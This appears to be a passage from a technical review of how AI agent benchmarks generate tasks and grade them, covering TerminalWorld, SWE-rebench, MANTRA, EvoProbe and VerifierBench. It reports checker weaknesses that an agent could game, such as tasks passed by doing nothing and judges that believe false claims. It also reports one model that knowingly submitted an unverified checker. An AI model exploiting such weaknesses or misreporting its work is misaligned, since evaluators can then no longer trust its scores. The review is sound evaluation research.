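Keren and colleagues tested six models as agents, in 11 combinations of agent and simulated customer. They report in their summary that Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the old tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones, but the second range mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the agent's pass^3 on airline tasks, which was 0.68 on the old tasks. In single attempts, its scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.44–0.61. From this still large drop, Keren and colleagues infer that agents often do well on older tests because those tests are saturated, not because the agents are robust.

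The new tasks are more varied than the old ones, but they are also longer, and their customers try to trick the agent. Lower scores are therefore not enough to establish that the old tasks were easy because they kept testing the same few tool combinations. Keren and colleagues measured the effect of the tricks separately by giving two agents airline and retail tasks before and after a model added the tricks, a step called hardening. Success fell by 36–55% when Gemini 3 hardened the tasks and by 16–37% when GPT-5.2 did, so they chose Gemini 3 for this step. With the same simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success in those two domains fell by 50–53% in total from the old tasks to the new ones, so hardening could account for most or all of that drop.

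A smaller experiment with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, points the same way. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed:

| Agent | Original tasks | Generated tasks | Generated and hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
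| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

Before the generated tasks were hardened, three of the four agents did better on them than on the original tasks, and the fourth did about the same. Small differences mean little because the original set has only 24 tasks and each agent had one run, but the results show no sign that new tool sequences alone made the tasks difficult. The new sequences might have done so if the generated tasks had been worded less clearly. A fairer test of the saturation argument would compare old and new tasks of the same length with equally helpful customers.

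Saturation doesn't fully explain the agents' losses either. GPT-5.2's fall from 0.92 to 0.59 on retail tasks fits that explanation, since it had been near the maximum score. But Qwen-32B fell from only 0.50 to 0.13 on airline tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.09 on telecom tasks after scoring 0.81 on the old ones. The agents' ranking also changed, and some losses depended heavily on which model simulated the customer.

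Gemini models wrote the customer-service tasks, checked them and made them harder, so comparisons between model families are less trustworthy. Any bias could help or hurt Gemini agents. The solvability check kept only tasks that Gemini 3 Flash could solve with hints, which should have helped it as an agent, but Gemini 3 Pro may be good at inventing tricks that work on a related model, which would have hurt it.

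The results do support the narrower conclusion that agents can handle short requests from cooperative customers well and still fail often when requests are long and customers are evasive. This is useful to a company that expects such customers, but it doesn't show that the agents' earlier success with easier customers was an illusion.

### Usage coverage and operational profiles

TASTE improves *structural coverage*, the variety of procedures a suite exercises. *Usage coverage* is how closely the mix of tasks matches what users ask for. Keren and colleagues say that a benchmark should reflect common patterns of tool use, but TASTE has no data on which patterns are common. Its plausibility prompt accepts unusual sequences, and the researchers set the length distribution by hand. A medoid is typical of the sequences the sampler generated, but those sequences may not be typical of an airline's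 calls.

Software engineers describe usage with an *operational profile*, a list of the things people do with a system and how often they do each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to build one and use it to guide development and testing. In an example for a telephone system, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call with no pager, 0.17 to an unanswered one and 0.15 to a fax. The failure rate in use is then the failure rate for each kind of request, weighted by its share of the total:

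$$\text{Failure rate in use} = \sum_k p_k \, \theta_k$$

Here p_k is the share of requests of kind k, and θ_k is how often the agent fails on them. The weights can matter more than the choice of agent. Suppose an airline's requests and a structurally varied test suite have these proportions:

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Share of test suite | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
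| One lookup or change | 60% | 10% | 95% |
| Two related changes | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Long chain of requests | 10% | 70% | 40% |

This agent succeeds on 85% of real requests but scores only 53.5% on the suite. The suite is still useful because it quickly exposes the agent's trouble with long chains. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail for its users. Fixing many faults may barely reduce how often users see failures. In an old study of IBM software, about a third of the recorded faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2.

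A tester can sometimes get both kinds of information from one suite. In the airline example, weighting the three success rates by the real shares gives 85%, however many tasks of each kind the suite contains. But this works only if the tasks of each kind resemble real ones. In τ^c-Bench, most customers try to mislead the agent whatever they are asking for, so reweighting its scores can't give a success rate for ordinary customers. The unhardened versions would be a better starting point.

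An average hides rare, serious failures, so Zhao recommends making separate claims about them. In the paper's example, a company accepts a billing assistant only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Reaching that confidence would take about 119 independent samples from the real mix of conversations, with no serious failures among them.

### Estimating a profile

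The simplest source for a profile is a log of past requests. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a formula that gives a range for each share, so that a short log doesn't look more precise than it is. If m of the M logged requests are of a certain kind, its estimated share lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s at 2, a log with 2 refunds among 20 requests gives a range of 9–18%, and one with 20 refunds among 200 gives 10–11%. A kind of request that never appears in the longer log could still make up 1% of use. The range doesn't allow for chance in which requests got into the log, and it can't correct for a change in what customers want.

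Few studies of language models have had such a log. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a split of 20% and 80% in their case study. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) based its weights on the sizes of its test sets and left real usage to future work. In that paper, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its overall success rate could be almost anywhere between the two, depending on the mix of questions.

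*CirrusBench* (2026) comes closer to real usage. Its 1,500 tasks come from the 20 categories of cloud-computing support with the most tickets. Server problems make up 18.7% of them and registration 14.7%. A score indicates how an agent would do on common tickets, but not on tickets outside those 20 categories.

### How far benchmarks match real work

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with employment in the United States. A language model assigned a sample of the tasks to job families and work activities from a government database, and its assignments agreed with human reviewers' judgments about 90% of the time.

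The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management makes up only 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks on computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prefer work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

Their figures also show that a large benchmark can be narrow. WebShop has 12,251 tasks but covers only 8.7% of the job families. GDPval, with 220 expert-written tasks, covers 47.8%, the joint highest of any benchmark in the study. But a single task is enough to cover a job family, so GDPval's high coverage doesn't mean that its tasks come in realistic proportions. Wang and colleagues also found that many automatically generated benchmarks consist of simplified fragments of work. If anything, τ^c-Bench has the opposite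 problem, because its customers pack so many requests into one conversation.

These counts depend on which benchmarks researchers include and how they classify them. Across all 43 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found tasks for 35 of the database's 41 work activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) classified 452 public benchmarks by the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24, with physical and managerial work missing. Wang and colleagues included some tests of physical and social tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

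Employment data show what people do at work, which may not be what they ask agents to do. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, made a more direct comparison with 76,155 real sessions of OpenClaw, an agent popular with software developers. They sorted the sessions and several benchmarks into the same categories. The distance between two sets is the share of tasks that would have to change category for the proportions to match:

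| Benchmark | Distance from OpenClaw sessions |
|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 27% |
| Claw-Eval | 54% |
| WorkArena | 80% |
| SWE-bench | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 97% |
| WebArena, OSWorld | 100% |

RealClawBench has an advantage because its tasks come from those sessions, but it was just as close (26%) to 11,638 later sessions that contributed no tasks. The 100% for WebArena and OSWorld means that their tasks don't fit any category of OpenClaw use. Lv and colleagues note that this doesn't make the tasks unrealistic. OpenClaw's users would be a poor guide for a company that wants an agent to operate websites. Lv and colleagues also define a score that weights each category by its share of real sessions, as in the airline example.

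Even a suite built from real requests can end up with a different mix of tasks than users asked for. RealClawBench keeps a request only if its builders can recreate the user's files and write a program to check the result, which excludes anything that depends on taste. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests to scientific agents, keeps the original mix because it doesn't require such programs, but it has to rely on judges to assess the work.

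## Generating tasks from real records, rule documents and seed examples

TASTE starts from a sequence of tool calls and invents a customer to fit it, so some of its tasks may be requests that nobody would make. Other generators start from existing records of real work, written rules, or tasks from an older benchmark. A language model fills in the rest of each task, and filters then discard most of the results. The filters also change the mix of tasks, because some kinds of work are much easier than others to rebuild and check automatically.

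### Recorded terminal sessions

Many programmers work in a terminal, a text window where they type commands and read the results. Some record their sessions and publish them on the website asciinema, which stores them as text. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned 80,870 of these recordings into 1,530 test tasks.

After an initial filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an instruction for each remaining recording, describing the final state the person wanted without naming any commands. The model also extracted a clean script of the recorded commands as the reference solution. A coding agent, Claude Code, then built a container (an isolated copy of the software the task needs) and repaired it until the script ran without errors. The agent was not allowed to substitute fake programs for real ones.

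A recording contains no tests, so the agent compared the files before and after the script ran and wrote tests for the differences. Chu and colleagues kept a task only if its tests gave the right result in three kinds of trial, each in a fresh container:

| What runs | Required result | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The full reference script | Every test passes | Tests that reject the known solution |
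| Nothing | Every test fails | Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing |
| Parts of the reference script | At least one test fails | Tests that accept unfinished work |

The second trial would have caught the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent passes with empty responses. But it also rules out useful tests that pass before any work has begun, such as a check that the agent left other files alone. SWE-bench relies on such tests to catch repairs that break something else. Without them, an agent in TerminalWorld could damage files that the task doesn't mention and still pass.

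The first trial shows only that the tests accept one solution, so they could still reject other correct ones. When agents solved a task, the median overlap between their commands and those in the reference script was only 21.4%, which is some evidence that the tests accept different solutions. For example, in one task that involves changing a disk image, the reference script creates device files by hand, but the agents passed using standard disk tools.

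About 2% of the recordings survived the whole process:

| Stage | Remaining | Main reasons for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 80,870 | |
| Filtered | 9,492 | Trivial sessions or sensitive content (37% of all recordings), full-screen programs such as text editors (27%) |
| Container works | 5,035 | The agent ran out of budget or the software running it failed |
| Tests pass the trials | 1,530 | Chu and colleagues' system judged the task unsolvable or uncheckable (61% of losses), or the budget ran out (37%) |

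Many of the lost recordings might have become good tasks with a larger budget, so this low share does not by itself show strict quality control.

Three of the paper's authors audited 150 of the finished tasks. They read each recording and wrote down what they thought the person was trying to do before looking at the generated task. By majority vote, 136 of the tasks (90.7%) were faithful to the recording. Some of the others left out the main goal and kept only a secondary step, or made a side effect the goal. An agent can still solve such a task, and its tests may be sound, but the task no longer represents the work the person did. At that rate, about 140 of the 1,530 tasks would be unfaithful to their recordings.

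Four authors also reviewed a subset of 200 tasks, called TerminalWorld-Verified. They ran each reference script step by step, repaired containers where necessary and confirmed that each task's instruction stated everything the tests required. The other 1,330 tasks did not get this review.

#### Comparison with Terminal-Bench

Chu and colleagues compared TerminalWorld's tasks with the 241 distinct expert-written tasks in two versions of Terminal-Bench. TerminalWorld's reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench's solutions. Its tasks range from a few commands to more than 50. Some of this extra variety comes from TerminalWorld having more than six times as many tasks.

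The tasks are also spread unevenly across categories. Chu and colleagues criticize Terminal-Bench for neglecting the automated testing and release of software, but only 14 of their own tasks are in that category, compared with 350 in scripting and automation.

The recordings aren't a random sample of terminal work. People chose to publish them, and Chu and colleagues describe most of them as planned demonstrations, not messy debugging sessions. The filters also removed every session in which someone opened a text editor, which programmers routinely do. So although people really performed most of these tasks, an agent's score on them doesn't show how often it would succeed at a programmer's daily work.

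Eight models scored between 49.0% and 62.5% on the 200 reviewed tasks, and between 57.0% and 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20. Chu and colleagues conclude from this that expert-written tasks miss some of the skills that real terminal work needs. That may be true, but eight models are too few to show it, because the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

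### Repository tasks that keep arriving

SWE-bench can draw on new bug reports indefinitely, but people have to work out how to install each project and run its tests. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated that step. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a single issue, included tests and changed no more than 15 files. This left about 153,400 candidates.

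A language model then read each project's documentation, wrote installation steps and revised them when they produced errors. In 31% of the projects, it found steps that worked for at least one task. Finally, a program ran the tests before and after the developers' fix, as SWE-bench does. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests.

The researchers trained a model on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified and used it to label the quality of these tasks, which nobody reviewed individually. On 413 examples held out of training, the model was right 79% of the time about whether the problem description was clear. Always giving the more common label would have been right 80% of the time, since it was correct for 329 of the examples. On whether the tests were fair, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. The labels therefore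 offer little protection against unfair tests, which were the most common serious fault that OpenAI found in its later audit of SWE-bench Verified.

The later *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 programming languages. The researchers reduced about 580,000 candidates to 32,079 tasks, keeping a task only if three language models all rated its description adequate and its tests gave the same results in three repeated runs. They built it mainly for training agents.

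Nebius also runs a leaderboard for evaluation, using recent tasks. The February 2026 edition has 57 tasks from 46 projects, and SWE-rebench (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 65.3%. The site marks a model's result in red if any task predates the model's release. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update added 110 tasks from March, April and part of May and replaced the small monthly batches with larger ones. Andriushchenko (2026) reports in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* that the collection had grown to 860 Python tasks by late June.

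Larger batches were a sensible change. With 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score has a standard error of about six points as an estimate of its success on other tasks of this kind. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points, which measures only the variation between five runs on the same tasks.

Scores from different months aren't comparable either. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% on January's tasks and 57.4% on February's, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook it. In February, Nebius also removed an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, began telling agents the names of functions that the tests call. These changes make the test fairer, but the gains don't show that either model improved. To measure progress with fresh tasks, a tester has to run both the old and new agents on them.

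A model can't have memorized the repair for a task that is newer than its training data, but it could still find the repair online if it has access. It may also know the rest of the project's code very well. Once a task is public, developers can train later models on it, so those models may have memorized the repair.

### Requirements that change inside a company

Public bug reports are little help to a company whose agents do specialized internal work. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Microsoft, which was moving its internal services to a new platform. Developers had already moved 11 services by hand, which took 20 to 25 weeks per service and more than 350 pull requests in total.

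The code before and after each move could not be used directly as a task and its reference solution, because the developers had also added features and fixed bugs during those months. No agent could be expected to reproduce changes unrelated to the move. The requirements also kept changing, so a fixed set of answers would soon have been out of date.

Saxena and colleagues propose a process in which developers write a short document for each kind of code change, such as replacing a graphics library that works only on Windows. A program then searches past code changes for keywords from the document. If the document describes what to look for but gives no exact keywords, a language model turns the description into a search pattern. The matching changes become the reference solution for that document. When a requirement changes, developers edit the document and run the search again.

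The researchers tested the process with 137 documents and four services, and compared the results with benchmarks that developers had built by hand. Every change the program selected was also in the hand-built set, so its precision was 1.0. Its recall, the share of the hand-picked changes it found, was 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.67 for the four services. The program therefore missed between a third and three-quarters of the changes, though Saxena and colleagues call its recall strong. Some omissions may have been correct, since an early version of the hand-built set included obsolete files.

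Saxena and colleagues grade agents by comparing their edits with the reference line by line. If the reference is missing a necessary change, an agent that makes the change appears to have made an unnecessary edit, and an agent that skips it loses no points. Line-by-line grading can also penalize a correct solution that differs from the developers' own, even though it would pass tests of the final result.

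The remaining human work is mostly writing the documents, and companies often have similar migration guides already. The benchmark can drop an outdated requirement at once, but a new one has no reference solution until developers implement it in at least one service.

### Written rules and a logic solver

Checks of the final state can miss rule violations, such as a skipped safety check. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a manual and a list of tools to generate tests of whether an agent follows a written procedure.

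A program splits the manual into passages, and a language model identifies which passages refer to each other. The program then picks a few related passages, favoring those it has used least, and the model writes four scenarios that involve them. The choice of passages strongly affects how natural the scenarios are. In a test that picked passages at random from a manual on airline cabin safety, one scenario had to combine bomb handling with a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

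In one scenario from an office manual, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The agent should check the inventory and then assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor. It should not create a purchase order.

The model, GPT-5.4, turns the relevant passages into two separate formal descriptions. The first is a list of checks on which tool calls must occur in this scenario, which must not, and in what order. The second states what must be true under the rules before the agent may call each tool, and what changes afterward. Z3, a logic solver, then looks for contradictions between the two descriptions. It takes a set of precise conditions and either finds a case that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists.

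The solver first looks for a sequence of calls that passes every check but breaks the rules for using a tool. In the monitor scenario, an early version of the checks required both calls but didn't specify their order. The solver found a sequence that assigned the worker before checking the inventory, and a language model added the missing check. The solver then looks for sequences that follow the tool rules but fail exactly one check. Such a check may be too strict, and a language model decides whether to delete it. There can be up to five rounds of repairs.

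#### What the solver proves

If the first search finds nothing, the solver has proved that no sequence of up to 16 calls can pass the checks while breaking the rules for the tools that the checks mention. This is much stronger than trying a few thousand sequences, because it covers every sequence up to that length. Anand and colleagues left out longer sequences because the solver would have taken much longer.

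The solver also can't check either description against the manual, because the manual isn't part of its input. Suppose a manual requires a manager's approval for purchases over $500, and the model writes "$500 or more" in both descriptions. The solver finds no conflict between them, and the benchmark marks an agent wrong for correctly buying a $500 chair without approval. Such shared mistakes are more likely when the same model writes both descriptions. Anand and colleagues read every case that passed and found none, although a reviewer could also overlook one this small.

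The checks also cover only tool calls, so they can't show whether an agent asked a customer to confirm a return. τ-bench's database comparison has the same limitation.

#### How many cases survived

MANTRA used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 cases from six manuals, and 297 of them (42%) passed the automatic process. People then removed 12 of these, some because a check required one exact piece of text, leaving 285 cases. MANTRA lets a person resolve the conflicts in rejected cases, but the researchers didn't do this for the 406 that failed the automatic process.

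The share of cases that made it into the final set varied a lot between manuals. It was 57 of 80 for τ²-Bench's airline policy, which has 1,313 words and 14 tools, but only 43 of 164 for the cabin safety manual, which has 16,644 words and 148 tools. Length doesn't fully explain this, because only 47 of 162 cases made it from a 1,338-word fan guide to working as a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. The finished suite probably contains too few of the rules that are hard to express formally, and agents may find some of those rules hard to follow too.

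Reading the accepted cases was a small part of the human work. For three of the six manuals, the researchers also had to build the tools and databases themselves.

### New tasks from old ones

A generator can also use tasks from an older benchmark as examples and learn from how agents solved the previous batch. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 17 tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Eight language models read the examples and wrote new tasks of the same general kind. Each new task comes with a container, a scoring program and a solution, and has four to six parts worth ten points in total.

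Candidate tasks go through three filters. First, a program confirms that the container starts and that the supplied solution gets full marks. Guo and colleagues point out that a task can pass this check and still be unsolvable, because an agent that sees only the instruction may have no way to find the information it needs. Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview attempts each task, and the researchers drop any on which it gets full marks. Finally, several agents examine the trial runs for shortcuts and for failures caused by the container rather than the agent. People check these findings, have faulty tasks repaired and choose which tasks to keep.

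The eight models then attempted every accepted task three times. They also judged a selected run of each task, describing what had worked and where the agent had gone wrong. GPT-5.6-Terra, which had the highest scores of the eight, condensed these judgments into recurring patterns, such as agents assuming how a system worked without testing this. The writers of the second batch received these patterns with instructions to make their tasks harder at those points.

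The models produced 169 candidate tasks over two rounds, and the researchers kept 66 (39%). This share is a poor measure of the candidates' quality because the researchers kept exactly one task per category from each model in each round, even if a model had written two good ones.

Only the three models that had written the hardest tasks took part in the second round. The average score on their tasks fell from 4.07 to 3.59 out of 10, and all eight agents did worse. Of the 144 combinations of agent and task in each round, agents passed all three attempts in 15 in the first round and 9 in the second. Guo and colleagues take this as support for using feedback to write new tasks. But each round had only 18 tasks from these models, and there was no second batch written without feedback, so the drop could have come from chance differences between the tasks.

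Even if the feedback works, tasks built around agents' weak points are better for finding faults to fix than for estimating how often agents succeed in everyday use. The score on each new batch depends heavily on how well its tasks target those weaknesses.

### How the sources compare

| Suite | What people supplied | What models supplied | How new tasks arise | Where a model may have seen the answer |
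|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalWorld | The recorded commands | Instructions, containers and tests | People upload recordings | In the public recording |
| SWE-rebench | Bug reports, repairs and tests | Installation steps and quality labels | Developers fix more bugs | In the project's code, if the model is newer than the repair |
| Microsoft's process | Documents and migrated services | Some search patterns | Developers edit documents and migrate services | Probably nowhere, if the code stays private |
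| MANTRA | Manuals, tools and databases | Scenarios, checks and tool rules | A program picks other passages | In the published suite |
| EvoProbe | Example tasks and the final selection | The new tasks | Models write another batch | In similar public exercises |

SWE-rebench's tasks are the most realistic of these in that people wrote the request, the solution and the tests for their own purposes. But its filters leave out projects that a model couldn't install and bugs that developers fixed without adding a test. MANTRA's rules mostly come from existing documents, but its requests are invented. EvoProbe's tasks follow Cybench's style, so they are no closer to real work than Cybench's are.

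MANTRA and EvoProbe can produce new tasks at any time, while the other three need people to do more work first. But a new task can still be contaminated. TerminalWorld's instructions are new, yet each task links to the public recording that shows how someone did it. Chu and colleagues cut off internet access in their main tests, which stops an agent from looking up the recording but doesn't help if the model saw it during training. SWE-rebench's dates offer better protection because a model can't have trained on a repair made after its release.

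The choice of generating model can affect scores as much as the choice of agent. In EvoProbe's first round, other models averaged 3.23 out of 10 on tasks written by GPT-5.6-Terra and 7.33 on tasks written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, although both generating models received the same examples and instructions. The eight agents' average scores across all tasks varied slightly less, from 4.23 to 7.74. The generating model also affects how many tasks pass validation. With GPT-5.4, about half of MANTRA's scenarios passed the solver's check within five rounds, but in one run with the smaller Qwen3.6, only 11 of 48 passed within 13 rounds.

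It is harder to tell whether tests written by a model favor models from the same family. Claude models wrote TerminalWorld's instructions and tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 got the highest score, but it may be the best of the eight models tested at terminal work. A tester could find out by having unrelated models build suites from the same recordings and checking whether the agents rank in the same order. EvoProbe's first round had eight task authors, but each wrote only six tasks, so any difference in the rankings could easily be due to chance.

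## Writing checkers automatically, and auditing them

In TerminalWorld and MANTRA, a model writes each task and its checker. Otherwise, people would have to write thousands of checkers for a generator that produces thousands of tasks. But a bad checker distorts the score of every agent that attempts the task, and experiments from late 2026 show that models often write bad checkers.

### Why a checker is harder to write than a solution

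*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) points out that an agent needs only one valid solution to a task, but a checker must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. In τ-bench's exchange task, an agent may look up thermostats before keyboards, fetch the order twice or word its messages in many ways and should still pass. An agent that exchanges the right two items but charges the wrong card should fail. The checker's writer must separate what the task requires from what it leaves open, which the instruction rarely spells out.

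*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) gives three reasons why a coding agent that writes good programs may still write bad checkers. First, the coding agent explores a live environment, but the checker will have only what an attempt leaves behind, such as a list of messages and two copies of a database. Second, some requirements appear only in a company's policy, such as a rule that the agent being tested must get the customer's confirmation before a refund. Third, a programmer normally tests a program by running it, but when the coding agent writes the checker, there are no attempts to run it on.

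### Four kinds of checker

| Kind | What it examines | Where it works well | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | The final database or files | All correct solutions end in the same state | Misses steps that leave no trace; passes an idle agent if nothing should change |
| Unit tests | How a program behaves when run | The task produces working code | Pass unfinished work; fail correct work that uses different names |
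| Rule-based checks | Tool calls, messages or files | The requirement is exact, such as the order of two calls | Reject alternatives that the author forgot; accept text that merely contains the right words |
| Model judge | Anything a model can read | Many different wordings are acceptable | Gives different verdicts on the same answer; believes false claims |

Zhang and colleagues measured some of these errors in the official checkers of published benchmarks. They built attempts they knew were right or wrong, for instance by removing one step from a reference solution, and ran the checkers on them. For 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the checker judged every attempt correctly. For 33 tasks, it accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. For the other 24, an agent that does nothing passes the comparison, as in the original τ-bench.

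Unit tests had a similar weakness. In 36 of 106 tasks from Datacurve's DeepSWE, the reference repair still passed every test with one block of its changes missing.

A state comparison also needs an environment whose state changes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a case in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records. When an agent submits a new record, the environment reports success but stores nothing, and the checker grades the content of the agent's request. The maintainers documented this design choice, but the agent isn't told about it. A pass shows that the agent wrote a suitable request, but doesn't show that it could have updated a patient's record.

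Model judges can read free text, but they are unreliable in ways that programs aren't. The benchmark MCP-Atlas has 500 tasks and uses a single judge to compare each answer with a list of facts. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the same answer twice, at a temperature of zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, yet it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that WebArena's judge has failed at even simpler problems, such as recognizing that 45 + 8 is not 63.

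### VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues tested how well models write checkers for agent tasks. A model received the instruction and environment an agent would get, but no reference solution. It then wrote a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any attempt, and it could test the program on its own attempts. The researchers then ran the finished checker on hidden test cases.

The benchmark has 4,993 hidden cases and 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Of the cases, 1,566 are valid: the 222 reference solutions, 840 versions with cosmetic changes, and 504 that reach the goal in a different way. The 3,427 invalid cases include unfinished work, near misses, and attempts to fool the checker.

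Nineteen models wrote checkers in the same harness, Pi. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1–70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid ones. The main score is the sum of these two percentages minus 100, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 62.1, and the lowest score was 10.6.

The results depended heavily on the kind of task. These are averages over the 19 models:

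| What the checker examines | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions and final state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code changes | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The middle row includes τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, and every model's checkers rejected more than half of the valid solutions in that group. Checking a single tool call is much easier, because the request and the tool's description together usually determine the correct arguments.

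The harness also affected scores, though not in a consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 with Pi and 66.2 with Claude Code, the highest score among all 36 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 with Pi but 26.2 with OpenAI's Codex.

#### Checkers that accept nothing

Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution they checked, valid or not. In the detailed records for nine of the models, such checkers accounted for 87.9–96.0% of false rejections. They also make the percentage for invalid solutions look better, because they reject all of those too.

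A separate batch of 222 checkers written by GPT-6 Astra shows how large this effect is. The batch accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of the checkers, about a third, rejected everything. Without those 75, the figures work out to about 97% and 92%, so the remaining checkers were fairly accurate.

#### Why self-tests miss this

In one τ²-bench banking task, the agent has to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why the customer is closing an account. It is also allowed to look up the customer's history of disputed charges, which doesn't change the database. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a checker that treats the use of any tool not on its permitted list as an unauthorized change. The list omitted this lookup, which all nine valid test cases include, so the checker rejected all nine.

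The model had tried the checker on its own solution, but that solution also left out the lookup, so the trial couldn't have revealed the mistake. The trial then failed because the model had used up its 20 allowed runs of the environment, and the checker could no longer replay the solution. The model wrote that it had never confirmed that a correct solution would pass, but submitted the checker anyway.

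Yin and colleagues traced the rejections by 16 checkers to conditions that the tasks didn't impose. Eight of the checkers never passed a correct solution during self-testing. The other eight passed their self-tests, but only because the model tested them on solutions that met the unnecessary condition. One checker for a Django repair rejected changes to any file named `__init__.py`, although the reference repair changes such a file. The model's own test solution changed a different file, and more test solutions that changed that file would not have exposed the problem. Testing the checker on bad repairs would not have exposed it either, because a checker that wrongly forbids a file can still reject bad repairs correctly.

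The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain failures, so they don't show how common each cause is. At a higher reasoning effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's score with Pi rose by only 0.5 points, and it ran out of environment runs on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4.

#### Auditing the source checkers

The hidden cases are useful only if their labels are right. Yin and colleagues labeled each case when they built it, then compared the label with the original benchmark checker's verdict and investigated any disagreement. They also repeated each run to see whether the verdict changed.

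The audit also used *mutation testing*, a method from the 1970s in which software testers deliberately break a program to see whether their tests catch it. The researchers changed one condition in a source checker at a time. For example, a refund checker might compare both the order number and the amount. If deleting the comparison of amounts changes no verdict, the test cases can't show whether that comparison works. In the final benchmark, the test cases detected all 1,410 such changes. But mutation testing can only alter existing conditions, so it can't reveal that a checker doesn't compare the amounts at all.

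The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because their source checkers were defective, though only a handful of separate mistakes caused these defects. It removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the shared program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another five tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for default arguments, and three SWE-bench tasks had errors in how the checker read its test reports.

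### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

If a checker's error rates are known, a tester can work out how they change an agent's score. Let p be the share of tasks the agent truly completes, a the share of valid solutions the checker accepts, and r the share of invalid ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{observed score} = a\,p + (1-r)(1-p)$$

GPT-6 Astra's checkers, the best in the common harness, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. With these checkers, an agent that truly succeeds 70% of the time would score about 49% (0.674 × 0.70 + 0.054 × 0.30), and one that succeeds 40% of the time would score about 30%. The better agent still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 19.

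Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed score} + r - 1}{a + r - 1}$$

For the first agent, this is (0.488 + 0.946 − 1) / 0.62, which recovers the 70%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

Dividing by 0.62 also magnifies chance errors. A standard error of 5 points in the observed score becomes about 8 points after correction, and a tester would need 2.6 times as many tasks to bring it back to 5. Errors in a and r also shift the corrected score. If the checkers actually accept only 60% of valid solutions, the same observed score of 49% implies a true success rate of about 80%.

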